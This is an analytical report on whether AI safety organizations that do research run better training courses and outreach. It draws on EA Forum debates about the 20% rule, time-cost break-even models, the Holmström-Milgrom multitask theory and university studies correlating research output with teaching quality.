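# Whether doing research makes an organization's training and outreach better

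## The claim, the objection and the organizations concerned

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Organizations in the field do direct work (also called object-level work), which addresses the problem itself, and field-building, which brings people into the field and equips them to contribute. Field-building covers training (courses, bootcamps and supervised research projects for newcomers) and outreach (talks, articles, videos and events that explain the field to outsiders). In this report, an organization is combined if its own staff do both research and field-building, and specialist if it does only field-building, even if it brings in outside researchers to teach.

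Some people in the field believe that doing research improves an organization's training and outreach. Others doubt that research has much to do with either. The answer affects whom a training programme should hire and whether a researcher who starts teaching should keep a research project going.

### The field and its programmes

AI safety is a small field. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that it has about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from an estimated 400 in total in 2022. The analyst listed organizations and made an intuitive guess from each one's team page, LinkedIn presence and published output. One commenter noticed that the new figures for past years were all higher than the old ones and suggested that the 2025 count might be 50 to 100% too low. The analyst replied that part of the difference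 came from a cruder model, which assumes that each organization has had its present number of staff every year since its founding. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a review of published writing on hiring in the field, found no good estimate for 2026 and called for one.

The training effort is very large compared with those numbers. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, by the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, relays an estimate that about 2,000 people will pass through AI safety research fellowships in 2026, more than the 2025 count found in the entire field. Much of the money comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Bergal (2026), who works on the funder's capacity-building team, reports in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that the team gave away over $150 million in 2025.

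A newcomer usually meets the field through a course. The best-known provider is BlueDot Impact, a specialist organization with a staff of seven. Its introductory course takes five days or five weeks, according to its *AGI Strategy* page. For each day or week, participants spend three hours reading and writing, then join about eight others in a facilitated two-hour video discussion. BlueDot reports more than 10,000 alumni. 80,000 Hours puts the number at 7,000 and adds that nearly 1,000 of them now hold full-time AI safety jobs. In a field of 1,100, that would mean almost everybody had taken a BlueDot course, so the two counts probably define the field differently. BlueDot also lets other groups run its courses without asking permission (Landes, *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses*, 2026). Student groups offer courses too. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an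 eight-week reading group in which teaching assistants lead small weekly sections.

Bootcamps teach technical skills. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, brought 26 people to London in May and June 2026 for about five weeks of machine-learning engineering (ARENA, 2026). Some of its graduates go on to mentored research programmes, where trainees carry out projects under experienced researchers. The most prominent of these is MATS, which began as a part-time project of Stanford students and whose mentors are researchers who work at other organizations. At LASR Labs, also in London, participants work full time for thirteen weeks and receive a stipend of £11,000. Many of their projects become conference papers.

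Outreach is more varied. 80,000 Hours counts its own podcast and its video channel *AI in Context* as outreach, along with *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might develop, and conferences where people with different views on AI meet.

### The meta trap

The worry behind the question is older than most of these programmes. It comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where their money and time do the most good, and through which many people came to AI safety before 2023. Its members had noticed that persuading two people to support a malaria charity does more good than supporting it alone, and that founding a student group that persuades dozens does even more. Wildeford (2015), then writing as Hurford, accepted this reasoning in *EA risks falling into a "meta trap". But we can avoid it* and had funded such work himself. He called the work "meta" because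 it is one level above the work it promotes, and he feared that a movement could become very good at growing but achieve little else.

His main example was a plan in which a donor pays an employee to find volunteer mentors, the mentors advise new university chapters, the chapters recruit students, and the students later give to charity. Each step is meant to multiply the result of the previous one, but any step can fail. Suppose each step works with probability *p* and, when it works, multiplies the result by *m*. After *n* steps, the expected result is (*pm*)ⁿ and the chance of any result is *p*ⁿ. With invented values of 0.8 for *p*, 2 for *m* and five steps, the expected return is about ten times the original, but the chance of any return is about one in three. So the plan may still be worth funding, as Wildeford said, but it is riskier than it looks from the multiplier alone. This calculation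 overstates the risk in one respect, because an employee who supports forty chapters will rarely see all forty fail.

Wildeford described a worse case, which he named after a joke from his college days about "Club Club", a club whose meetings deal only with how to recruit and keep members. If the chapters in the example told students that founding chapters was the best thing they could do, the chain would never reach a charity. He also argued that people who do meta work need opinions about the direct work it supports, since otherwise they cannot tell whether they are helping. This last point is the most relevant to the present question because it concerns what field-builders have to know rather than how many of them a movement should have.

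Wildeford did not think that the movement had fallen into the meta trap. He proposed closer scrutiny of plans many steps removed from their effect, and he wanted more people to have a substantial stake in direct work. He gave half of his own donations to direct work as his stake. Donating doesn't teach someone much about how to do the work, and his proposal doesn't require any one organization or person to do both direct and meta work. The meta trap is therefore a good argument for a movement that contains plenty of direct work, but a much weaker argument for organizations that combine the two.

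He also valued direct work because it attracts recruits. GiveWell, an organization that researches charities, spent little on marketing and credited its growth mainly to the quality of its research. Stefan Schubert, commenting on the post, agreed that good direct work attracts people but expected the effect to fade once a movement has a few examples to point to. Schubert was also less worried in general, because he thought most people undervalue indirect work. Attracting people is separate from teaching them better, since a research group might draw in excellent applicants and then train them badly.

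Wildeford later noted that Rohin Shah had added three traps to the list and that a commenter, Howie, had added two more. The relevant part of that exchange concerns feedback. Each level of a long chain tends to base its decisions on a number. A team that supports student groups may count large groups, and the groups may count pledges to donate. A group can raise its count by using free food and some social pressure to sign up students who soon lapse, and the team above it will see only growth. Exaggeration also compounds, so if four levels each overstate their effect by a quarter, the total will be almost two and a half times the true figure. On this view, direct work might teach a movement more, partly because its results are harder to misjudge.

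An AI safety course is meant to reduce risk through the people who complete it, the jobs they get and the work they then do. Completions and jobs are easy to count, but the value of the work may take years to show, and judging it requires an understanding of the research.

### Three claims

The idea that research improves field-building includes claims about three kinds of work, and evidence for one claim does little to support the others.

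Doing research may help an organization write better curricula. Someone currently doing research should know which papers colleagues still rely on, which results have not held up, and which skills a junior researcher needs in the first month. Someone who only reads the literature learns some of this late and some of it never. If the claim is right, courses written by active researchers should drop superseded material sooner than other courses, and students of equal ability should do better research after taking them. It would count against the claim if a specialist organization did just as well by paying a few outside researchers to check its syllabus once a year.

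The claim about research problems for trainees looks stronger at first. A good problem is one that nobody has solved, that somebody will want solved, and that a newcomer can finish in about thirteen weeks. Finding one takes judgement that is hard to write down. The claim would be supported if projects from active researchers were completed more often and other people built on them more, provided the trainees were comparable. Strong applicants seek out well-known mentors, so better results could be a selection effect, meaning that they come from who took part and not from what the mentor did. The claim would be weaker if results depended on the hours a supervisor gives, or on skill at managing people, whatever the supervisor's own research. Two sources hint at this. Zurek holds that a great research manager need not be a great researcher, and 80,000 Hours remarks that an academic who cares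 little for mentorship will not develop much talent.

The remaining claim is that doing research reduces hype, meaning statements to an audience that go beyond the evidence. Bergal lists misrepresenting key ideas to broad audiences among the ways field-building can do harm. An organization's own researchers are supposed to notice when this happens, but they have to see the text before it goes out and have enough standing to change it. If they do, the public statements of combined organizations should stay closer to the evidence than specialists' statements about the same findings. But a research organization also has its own results to promote, and a specialist usually has none. If publicity that researchers wrote or approved turned out to be just as exaggerated as other publicity, that would cast doubt on the claim.

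### The objection

Sceptics can accept that researchers know useful things and still argue that each activity has its own feedback loop, through which results reach the people who decide how to do it next time. Researchers learn from experiments and reviewers. A course team learns from participants and from the employers who hire them or turn them down, and a video team learns from viewers. Researchers will not learn from a failed experiment that the third week of a course confuses people. On this view, combining the activities in one organization may save money, because they share an office, a legal budget and perhaps a donor, but it does not improve the quality of any of them.

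The disagreement is about whether research and field-building are complements, meaning that each becomes more productive when the organization also does the other. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Bergal that direct work is complementary to capacity building, though he gives no mechanism in the short statement she quotes. In principle, one could test this by closing the research side of a combined organization, leaving the training staff and their budget unchanged, and seeing whether the training gets worse. A decline would be evidence of a spillover, an improvement in one activity that comes from doing another. If nothing changed, the sceptics would be right. The training might even improve if research had been taking up its teachers' time.

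Field-builders often describe their feedback as good, which gives the objection some support. 80,000 Hours says that field-building produces fast, concrete feedback, because an organizer can survey participants and use the answers to improve the next round. Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that field-building often has shorter feedback loops than other kinds of work. This is probably true of what surveys can measure. Participants can report that a session was dull or that they changed their career plans, but they are unlikely to know if the course taught them a research approach that specialists had already given up.

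ARENA judges itself by how well it finds good participants, teaches them the machine-learning skills that safety work needs, introduces them to the community and speeds their move into the field. It can check most of this without running experiments. But to decide which skills safety work needs, it needs some source of knowledge about current research.

Direct work also does not always teach practitioners much. A grantmaker whom Zurek interviewed said that feedback in policy work is so weak and slow that even experienced advocates cannot tell which of their actions helped. If so, the case for having active practitioners teach should be weaker in policy than in technical research, where researchers can at least see an experiment fail.

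### Organization, teacher and knowledge

Arguments on both sides tend to conflate three questions: whether the organization does research, whether the person teaching does, and whether that person knows current research, however they learned it. The answers can differ. MATS is a specialist organization whose mentors are active researchers. A research institute may assign its courses to full-time teachers who have not run an experiment in years. A BlueDot facilitator may follow the literature closely but publish nothing. And since anyone can use BlueDot's materials, the person who wrote a curriculum may not be the person who teaches it.

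If active researchers do teach better, a specialist organization could invite some of them to teach without starting a laboratory. The case for a combined organization also requires that a common employer adds something to what the same researchers would contribute as visitors. They might talk to the training staff more often, for example, or feel freer to object to a misleading article. These effects are plausible, but they come from proximity and authority, and an organization could get them in other ways or fail to get them even if it employed both researchers and trainers.

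People disagree about how much a teacher can learn without doing research. 80,000 Hours says field-builders should understand the technical basics, especially if they design curricula, and recommends two newsletters for keeping up with developments. Zurek goes further, arguing that field-builders depend on tacit knowledge of how the field works and what it needs, which they cannot get from reading groups. But the route she describes from her own career was a fellowship for field-builders, with a mentor and many new contacts, rather than a research project. Her argument therefore supports being close to researchers more than it supports doing research.

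Past research experience may also be enough to provide the benefit, even if an organization's staff no longer do research. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* advises people to gain some experience in the field before founding organizations, including field-building ones, because founders constantly have to make judgements without a mentor to defer to. Someone could meet that standard and then give up direct work for good. Bergal in effect recommends this for many recent hires at research and policy organizations, who she thinks would do more good by founding or joining capacity-building organizations. They will keep most of their advantage if past experience is enough, but if the benefit depends on doing research now, it will start to fade when they leave and may not last long in a field that changes this quickly.

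The evidence comes from several sources, each with limitations. Practitioners have argued from their own experience, which is the most directly relevant evidence but also the easiest to interpret in favour of the career they already have. Universities have compared research output with teaching quality across thousands of academics, and other studies have followed doctoral students or checked press releases against the papers behind them. Those samples are far larger than any in AI safety, but a tenured lecturer with a fixed syllabus works under different conditions from the staff of a five-week bootcamp. AI safety programmes publish survey results and job placements, but they mostly collect the data themselves from people they selected, usually without a comparison group. The histories of particular organizations show what happened when research and training were combined or separated, but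 there are few of them, and funding, staff and the state of AI were changing at the same time.

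## The case for researchers doing field-building, and what it costs

The fullest version of the practitioners' case is a short post on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, together with the argument in its 32 comments. *There is no separate community building track* (Cotton-Barratt, 2022) objects to the idea that people should join either a camp that does direct work or one that does community building, its term for field-building. Field-builders prepare people for complicated work, and Cotton-Barratt expected a separate camp to know too little about that work to prepare them well. He could see the appeal of separate camps, since specialization usually brings large benefits, but he thought better knowledge of the work would improve some field-building and turn some from harmful to useful.

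### The 20% rule

Cotton-Barratt's rule of thumb was that field-builders should spend at least 20% of their time on the details of what direct work needs. They could do this for a day a week, ten weeks a year or one year in five, but he would not spread it over a longer cycle because the knowledge goes stale. They could use the time to do some direct work, to read or, especially, to ask people who do direct work what is holding them up. A field-builder could therefore follow the rule for a whole career without running an experiment. He also wanted researchers to contribute to field-building by giving talks, mentoring junior people and meeting promising newcomers whom field-builders send to them.

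The rule has large exceptions. It does not cover education, by which Cotton-Barratt meant spreading a general idea without trying to shape a particular community. It also does not cover facilitators, as long as someone better informed decides what kind of field-building to do. In the comments, he suggested that caterers, lawyers and most software engineers do not make such decisions. People who choose a website's features, plan a marketing campaign or run an introductory course from week to week make many small choices that depend on the project's purpose, and for them he would accept a little under 20% but not less than 10%. One commenter guessed that between 25 and 70% of people in field-building make no decisions about what the work should be. Cotton-Barratt thought that more than 90% of the roles people usually have in mind involve some such decisions, and he suggested that the required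 share should rise with the level of the decision.

Given these exceptions, his argument hardly applies to the large share of outreach that only tells people a problem exists. A short introductory course is a mixed case, because it aims to educate but the person running it belongs to his 10-to-20% group. The argument applies most clearly to choosing trainees, choosing their research projects and deciding which programmes to build.

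Cotton-Barratt picked 20% because it felt reasonable, and he would have found 12% or 30% plausible but not 2% or 80%. That same week, Emma Williamson asked for more than 50% in a companion post, *Community Builders Spend Too Much Time Community Building*. Cotton-Barratt thought this was very reasonable for student organizers but probably too much for people later in their careers. Another commenter wanted newcomers to do about six months of intensive direct work or research first and then drop to 20%.

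He offered as evidence three works he considered among the best material for field-building: *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival; *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction; and *Cold Takes*, a blog. All three authors had thought hard about the underlying problems, and he did not believe this was a coincidence. He may be right, but he chose the examples because they had succeeded, and nobody has counted the books by equally knowledgeable people that found no readers. The three were also unusually good writers, a skill that most researchers lack and a specialist in outreach might have.

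### How much detail a decision needs

Claire Zabel, who made field-building grants at what is now Coefficient Giving, replied that she agreed with this view less than she once had. She still thought that field-builders should put in a lot of work at the start to learn the outline of each problem, form a view about which ones matter most and work out whom to trust. She also thought that, for people who recruit through conversation, understanding the work much better than their potential recruits do is somewhere between helpful and necessary. But keeping up with new directions in AI safety research almost never changed what she did, because her decisions didn't depend on that much detail. When she asked AI safety researchers whom they wanted to hire, they described very intelligent, hard-working people who had great talent for mathematics or computer science and understood the team's goals,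 and they had been giving the same answer for years.

She could make a rough comparison from her own career. She had spent several years on biosecurity strategy and formed detailed views of her own. She had never gone as deep on AI, where she relied on people she trusted and interviewed them about every six months. For most field-building decisions, she did not find her own biosecurity views much more useful than trusting and interviewing others would have been. She put the useful share of her time at perhaps 5 to 10%, though she might also have learned something from socializing with people who do direct work.

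This is better evidence than most in the debate, because the same person tried both methods. But she was judging her own decisions, and she might not notice mistakes caused by gaps in her knowledge. A grantmaker's decisions are also coarser than a teacher's. Someone deciding whether to renew a training programme's grant needs to know whether its graduates are good, while someone writing the lessons for its fourth week needs to know which of two techniques researchers still use. Cotton-Barratt replied that Zabel had unusually good access to experts and that other people could not count on the same shortcut. He also suggested finer questions that her method might miss, such as what sort of person could start a new research team, or which areas have too few people.

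A second long reply came from a leader of 80,000 Hours, apparently its co-founder Benjamin Todd. Todd found it very useful to spend 3 to 5% of his time talking to leading people in direct work, and he regretted doing less of it after the pandemic stopped him going to conferences. To learn more about a subject, he preferred to read and talk to many people in the field. If he had to write about biosecurity, he would learn what he needed as he wrote, and he saw no sense in first working at a biosecurity company for several years. He also had many projects waiting that required no further knowledge.

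The 3 to 5% covers only meetings and conferences, so it isn't a flat rejection of the 20% rule. Staff at 80,000 Hours also learn about research when they write about a problem or prepare to interview a guest, and Todd thought many of them probably reached 20% or more in total. He opposed setting aside a fifth of the week for direct work as a side project. He preferred that people spend a few years in direct work early in their careers, or use the 10% of their time that staff might have for their own projects. Cotton-Barratt agreed that these were easier gains than asking professional field-builders to give up a fifth of their time. Neither man was asking every field-builder to spend a fifth of the week on research.

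A third exchange was about what sort of knowledge helps. A commenter who worked on the EA Forum had spent a week on Eliciting Latent Knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, and asked whether the forum had improved as a result. A commenter who worked on LessWrong, a neighbouring forum where many AI safety researchers write, said that in expectation it probably had, since his own views on such problems affected many of his decisions about the site. The EA Forum commenter was doubtful. He read technical papers while flying, and the main effect was that he could make better TikToks about obscure theorems. Cotton-Barratt proposed that he would gain more from spending half the week on the problem and the other half asking people whether solving it would help, what counts as progress and who would be good at it. Someone selecting trainees has to judge who would be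 good at the work, and a week alone on the problem would not teach that very well.

Another colleague at LessWrong feared that never having been an alignment researcher would be the main reason he failed to steer the site well. He had reason to know, but he was predicting the benefit of an experience he had not had. A different commenter was reminded of the old belief that academics should both teach and do research. He accepted some of its logic but thought that universities apply it dogmatically and underrate the benefits of specialization. Universities have at least measured the relationship between teaching and research, which nobody in this thread was in a position to do.

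### Knowledge that comes from failure

A newer argument, posted on LessWrong in 2026 by a former field-builder who had since turned to research, goes further than Cotton-Barratt's by claiming that reading and conversation are not enough. A good guide to a field has tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully put into words, and the writer knows no way to get it except by going through the field's disappointments. A field-builder should have had a research bet fail, spent a year on something they couldn't explain to anyone, and tried to get a strange idea taken seriously. In the writer's view, someone who has never had these experiences cannot help a newcomer through them.

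The writer's main example is what happens after a course ends. About three years earlier, some people who had taken BlueDot's course had become stuck. They had believed that taking one course after another would eventually make them researchers, and they found the next step much harder than they expected. A couple gave up on AI safety. Some MATS graduates did not know what to do next either, and people who had taken introductory courses in 2026 described similar trouble. The complaint deserves attention, but a lack of research experience among the organizers is only one possible cause. The later programmes may have had too few places, or the courses may have been vague about the odds of getting into them. A specialist could fix the second problem by publishing the next programme's acceptance rate.

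The argument borrows the phrase "skin in the game" from the essayist Nassim Taleb, who uses it for people who bear the consequences of their own decisions. Bearing them gives people an incentive to correct their errors, which otherwise persist. But losing a year to a bad research idea doesn't give a researcher that incentive when designing a course, because a bad course harms the trainees instead. The experience may make the researcher more sympathetic or better informed, which is a separate benefit. An organization would have skin in the game in Taleb's sense if it had to hire from its own training programme, because its research teams would then suffer when the training was poor.

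The argument from tacit knowledge is stronger. A researcher who has abandoned several projects may recognize early that a trainee's project is failing, and might struggle to write down how. The writer concedes that psychiatrists help people whose conditions they have never had, but thinks AI safety is strange enough to need someone with firsthand experience, much as most good football managers used to play. But most football managers have stopped playing, so if the comparison is right, it supports hiring people with past research experience and does little to settle whether they should keep a project going. This fits the writer's own advice that field-builders take about six months off to try some unusual research, and that people who want to run an incubator first spend a year starting an organization.

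The writer also worries about sameness. Someone who doesn't know which research is promising can send trainees to established mentors, but the mentors may work at AI companies with their own reasons for preferring certain problems. To show the danger, the writer uses a theorem by Scott Page, who studies collective decisions. For a group whose estimates are averaged together,

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates.

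If the true value is 10 and two people guess 6 and 14, each has a squared error of 16, but their average is exactly right. If both guess 6, each is just as accurate, but their average has a squared error of 16. The theorem is sound, but a research field does not average its members' guesses, and the theorem does not require the field-builder to be a researcher. A field-builder with a favourite research direction might even push every trainee towards it. To get variety, a programme could recruit mentors who disagree with each other.

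The post praises Principles of Intelligence, an organization that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, because its founders did research and so could tell which visitors had good ideas. The writer works on similar topics, knows some of the people involved and admits to being clearly biased. The claim covers only technical research, since the writer had less experience of governance.

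### Where the signals go

Much of the disagreement between Zabel and Cotton-Barratt is about how often news from research should change field-building decisions. One way to check the sceptics' claim about separate feedback loops is to follow the signals through each activity and see who receives them.

A researcher may know within days that an experiment has failed. Colleagues criticize the result over the following weeks, and reviewers take months. It may take years to see whether other people have built on it. The researcher and a few people nearby get the early feedback, and others often never hear of it because researchers seldom publish failures.

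A course team gets survey answers as soon as a session ends, completion figures within weeks and news of graduates' jobs within months. It takes longer to learn whether a graduate does good research, and the person who finds out is the graduate's manager, who has no routine reason to tell the course team. Outreach teams get the fastest feedback. A video team can see within hours how many people are watching and when they stop. It learns much less about whether viewers ended up believing something true, since few teams test this and an expert who notices an error may close the page without reporting it.

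In training and outreach, the people who can act on feedback get the quick signals but mostly miss the more important ones. Doing research could help fill these gaps. For example, a researcher might try a technique taught in a course and find that it works only on the small model in the original paper. A colleague who writes the course could drop the technique from the next edition, while a specialist would have to wait for somebody to publish the failure. If a research team notices that every new recruit loses a month because nobody has taught them to manage large experiments, a bootcamp's organizers could change its timetable in response. In outreach, a researcher whose striking result shrinks in a larger test could ask for a correction to the video about it.

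Teaching can also improve a researcher's own work. If three successive groups of students misunderstand an argument at the same point, the researcher who made it may discover that a step is missing.

The researcher whose technique failed has to know that the course teaches it, and the course team has to be willing to change that week's material, neither of which is guaranteed by sharing an employer. Fast feedback also matters less if the team revises its syllabus only every January and July, since hearing about a failure in March is then no better than hearing about it in June. The team could learn most of what it would learn in a shared office from a phone call before each revision, much like Zabel's interviews every six months, provided the caller asked the right questions. Daily contact has a clearer advantage in supervised projects, where the supervisor makes decisions every week and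 a trainee has only about thirteen weeks.

The recruit who cannot manage large experiments is a slightly different case, because the research team learned about the gap by employing someone. An organization that hires its own graduates learns directly what other training programmes have to ask employers. This seems to be one of the few benefits that come from combining research and training, although an organization that only does training could get much of it by calling its graduates' managers a year later.

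### How much better the field-building has to be

Knowledge takes time to acquire, and the time has to come from somewhere. Suppose that what a field-builder achieves is the number of hours worked multiplied by the quality of each hour. If a share *r* of the time moves to research and quality rises by a fraction *g*, the output holds steady only if

(1 − *r*)(1 + *g*) = 1, so *g* = *r*/(1 − *r*).

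Under the 20% rule, the quality of work must rise by 25% for the remaining 80% of the time to produce as much as all of it did before. If the rule took 10% of the time, quality would have to rise by 11%.

Todd believed that the true loss was much higher. In a large team, he said, people have only 30 to 60% of their time free to push their main priority forward. If a side project takes 20 percentage points of that, it uses between a third and two-thirds of that free time. The quality of the remaining work would have to rise by between 50 and 200% to make up for it. This assumes that the side project displaces no meetings and that only the free time is productive. The loss might be smaller with a ten-week block, which Cotton-Barratt also allowed, because someone away from the team also misses its meetings.

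Cotton-Barratt's gut impression was that 80,000 Hours would have about 30% more impact if its knowledge of direct work doubled without taking any of its time. He later widened this to somewhere between 20% and 100% for each doubling, and expected it to vary by activity. The table combines his guesses with the costs above. Its last three columns give the factor by which knowledge would have to grow for field-building to break even.

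| Share of productive time moved | Rise in quality needed | Growth in knowledge, at 20% per doubling | At 30% per doubling | At 100% per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 1.5 times | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 20% | 25% | 2.3 times | 1.8 times | 1.25 times |
| 33% | 50% | 4.7 times | 2.9 times | 1.5 times |
| 67% | 200% | 65 times | 18 times | 3 times |

If the loss is just 20%, his central guess makes the rule look reasonable for someone who starts with little knowledge. A newcomer could easily know 1.8 times as much after a year of Fridays, but someone who already talks to researchers every week probably could not. If the loss is at the upper end of Todd's estimates, the rule fails unless knowledge matters far more than its advocate supposed.

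The same guesses imply a best share of time for acquiring knowledge, if we assume that knowledge is proportional to the share *s* spent on it. Let each doubling of knowledge raise quality by a fraction *d*. Output is then proportional to (1 − *s*)*s*ᵏ, where *k* = log₂(1 + *d*), and it is highest when *s* = *k*/(1 + *k*). The best share is about 21% if *d* is 20%, 27% if *d* is 30%, and half if *d* is 100%. So "at least 20%" follows quite closely from Cotton-Barratt's own guesses, even though he said he had plucked the figure out of the air. Zabel's 5 to 10% would be best if a doubling raised quality by only 4 to 8%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the size of *d*, which nobody has measured. The assumption about knowledge is also crude, because people keep some of what they learned in earlier years and pick up more at lunch, which would lower the share of deliberate study they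 need.

Breaking even is a low standard. Todd said that spending 10% of one's time to gain 30% was only a so-so use of attention. By the formula above, it would raise total output by 17%, but he thought managers at 80,000 Hours should look for bigger gains, such as tripling a programme as fast as possible. An organization that could easily find more good applicants might do better to expand than to do research, unless its graduates were learning the wrong things, because expanding would then teach those things to more people.

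The sum changes if the research is worth doing for its own sake. Let *v* be the value of an hour of this research divided by the value of an hour of field-building before the change. The required rise in quality falls to

*g* = *r*(1 − *v*)/(1 − *r*).

If an hour of research is worth half as much as an hour of field-building, moving 20% of someone's time to research breaks even only if their remaining field-building improves by 12.5%. If the two are worth the same, any improvement in field-building is a net gain. If research is worth more, the person should be doing it regardless of its effect on their teaching. The value of *v* depends heavily on who does the research. A field-builder with one day a week and no research training will probably produce little, so *v* will be close to zero and the required improvement will be close to the full 25%. A five-week bootcamp that has its teaching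 staff run experiments will probably be in this position for a while.

An established researcher already has the knowledge, so the only question is whether an hour of reviewing a syllabus or meeting a newcomer is worth more than an hour of research. It often may be, since a few hours can improve a course that hundreds of people take. To limit the time experts spend, a commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* suggested that they contribute knowledge and a judgement about what matters, while AI tools, volunteer facilitators and people with experience of building courses do much of the rest. The practitioners' case is therefore much stronger for researchers who give some time to field-building than for field-builders who take up research. Researchers can help with field-building as visitors to a specialist organization, and many already do.

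### Why the measured activity crowds out the other

So far the calculation has assumed that people spend their time as planned. In practice, one activity may have a deadline and a visible result while the other has neither. *Self-investment I think community builders should do* describes this problem for field-builders. Group members keep asking for things, and because they are hard to refuse, organizers lose time for learning. Inexperienced organizers who mean to spend 75% of their time on the group may also misjudge how much work fits into that time.

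The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 why good intentions may not be enough. In their multitask model, an employer wants two things from an employee but can measure only one of them well. Rewarding the measured task makes the employee work harder at it. If time spent on one task is time lost to the other, the reward also draws effort away from the task that nobody measures. The employer should take this loss into account when setting the reward. In simplified notation, the best rate of reward for the measured task is

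α = (*B*₁ − *cB*₂)/(1 + *N*),

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, *c* is the effort that the unmeasured task loses for each unit the measured task gains, and *N* is an allowance for how noisy the measure is and how much the employee dislikes risk. Take invented values of 10 for *B*₁ and 8 for *B*₂, and ignore noise. If each extra hour on the measured task costs the other task half an hour, the best reward is 6. If it costs a full hour, the best reward is only 2. Should the unmeasured task be worth 12, the answer becomes negative, and rewarding the measured task does harm. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a flat salary can be best even when the employer measures one task perfectly, provided that the other is essential and the employee is willing to do some of both without a bonus. They discussed schoolteachers,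 whose pupils' test scores are easy to reward while curiosity is not.

This can happen without a bonus, because a funder that renews grants according to attendance also rewards attendance. Hawking (2022), in *Bad omens in current community building*, argued that student groups had come to optimize for engaging large numbers of new people, at the expense of goals that are as important but harder to measure, including good reasoning. He thought this drove away many of the people the movement most needed. *Running a professional engine on hobbyist fuel* describes slow changes in people's lives as much harder to see than a headcount at an event. Its author, an organizer, spent far longer than the recommended three hours on a report because the reader would otherwise miss those changes. Both writers have a grievance about how others judge such work, and neither measures how much effort moved,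 but they describe the same mechanism as the model.

When one organization does both research and training, it isn't obvious which would be neglected. A course has a fixed start date and participants expecting it, so in the short run it will tend to displace experiments that can be postponed. Reputation may have the opposite effect. *AI safety undervalues founders* contends that training programmes have relatively low status compared with the research organizations they helped to build, so an ambitious employee may put more effort into a paper than into teaching. Universities that promote people for their publications have a similar problem. A research organization could neglect training for the same reason that a student group neglects learning.

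Holmström and Milgrom recommended putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, so that strong rewards for the first don't draw effort away from the second. This favours separate jobs for research and field-building, though one organization could still contain both. The recommendation would weaken if the two activities were complements in one person's work. In the formula, *c* would then be negative, because effort on one task would encourage effort on the other, and the employer could reward the measured task more strongly than its own value would justify. This may be true of researchers who supervise trainees on their own projects, since an hour of supervision also moves the research forward. Leaving a half-finished experiment to answer emails about a reading group probably doesn't help the research in the same way.

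## Correlations between research output and teaching quality in universities

Universities have long asked the same people to do research and to teach, and they keep records of both. Academics' publications are easy to count, and students regularly fill in questionnaires about their lecturers.

Observers have debated since the late 1800s whether teaching and research help or hinder each other, according to the encyclopedia article *Teaching and Research, the Relationship Between*. *The Nexus of Teaching and Research* (2020), a literature review by HEQCO in Ontario, traces research on the question to the 1970s, when many academics thought that a growing emphasis on research was harming teaching. They also believed that teaching and research naturally belong together, an idea associated with the Prussian reformer Wilhelm von Humboldt. Ramsden and Moses (1992) compared the strength of this belief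 to religious conviction.

Academics give similar reasons to AI safety practitioners for thinking that research improves teaching. Marsh and Hattie (2002), in *The Relation Between Research Productivity and Teaching Effectiveness*, add that textbooks in a fast-moving subject are out of date, so students may first hear of a new result in a lecture, and that students find it more authentic to hear about work from the person who did it.

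### An average correlation of 0.06

John Hattie and Herbert Marsh, who study education, became interested in the link between research and teaching when an author of an Australian university guide advised students to find the university with the most research and not go there. Their colleagues were disgusted, and the two men looked for evidence that the advice was wrong. *The relationship between research and teaching* (1996), their meta-analysis, combined 498 correlations from 58 earlier studies. They later told the story in *One Journey to Unravel the Relationship Between Research and Teaching* (2004).

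Earlier studies measured research and teaching in many ways. *Are great teachers poor scholars?* (Figlio and Schapiro, 2017) lists the usual measures. Those for research include publications, citations, grants, awards, hours worked and ratings by colleagues. Those for teaching include student questionnaires, ratings by colleagues, hours worked and teaching awards.

The weighted average correlation in the meta-analysis was 0.06, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. The two measures therefore share about a third of 1% of their variation (0.06² = 0.0036). If both qualities follow a bell curve, a researcher more productive than 98% of colleagues would, on average, be a better teacher than about 55% of them, and an above-average researcher would have a 52% chance of being an above-average teacher. An earlier review by Feldman, *Research Productivity and Scholarly Accomplishment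 of College Teachers* (1987), also found a very small positive association.

An average can hide a strong relationship in some places and a negative one in others, so Hattie and Marsh looked for moderators, which are conditions that change the size of a relationship. The type of university, the subject, and how teaching or research was measured made no difference.

Time was a partial exception, because people who spent more hours on research tended to spend fewer on teaching, with a correlation of −0.17. But Hattie and Marsh found that the extra research hours came mostly from activities other than teaching, and that people who spent more time on teaching were not better at it. The break-even calculations for field-builders assumed that every hour of research takes an hour away from field-building, and this finding suggests that the loss may be smaller. The comparison is limited, because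 lecturers have to give their scheduled lectures however much research they do, while a field-builder who spends Fridays on research may simply run fewer events.

### Whether time and ability cancel out

In the 1980s, Marsh had proposed that the near-zero correlation might come from two effects cancelling out. The same talents might make someone good at both research and teaching, while each job takes time and enthusiasm away from the other. If so, an organization that wants to combine the two would improve both by giving talented people more time.

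In simplified form, with every quantity on a standard scale, the model gives

correlation of research and teaching ≈ *ac* × (correlation of abilities) + *bd* × (correlation of times),

where *a* and *c* are the effects of ability on teaching and research, and *b* and *d* are the effects of time. Cancellation requires a positive first term and a negative second term of about the same size. The follow-up by Marsh and Hattie tested this with 182 academics in 20 departments of one university. They compared the academics' publications and student ratings, and asked them about their ability, motivation, working time and beliefs.

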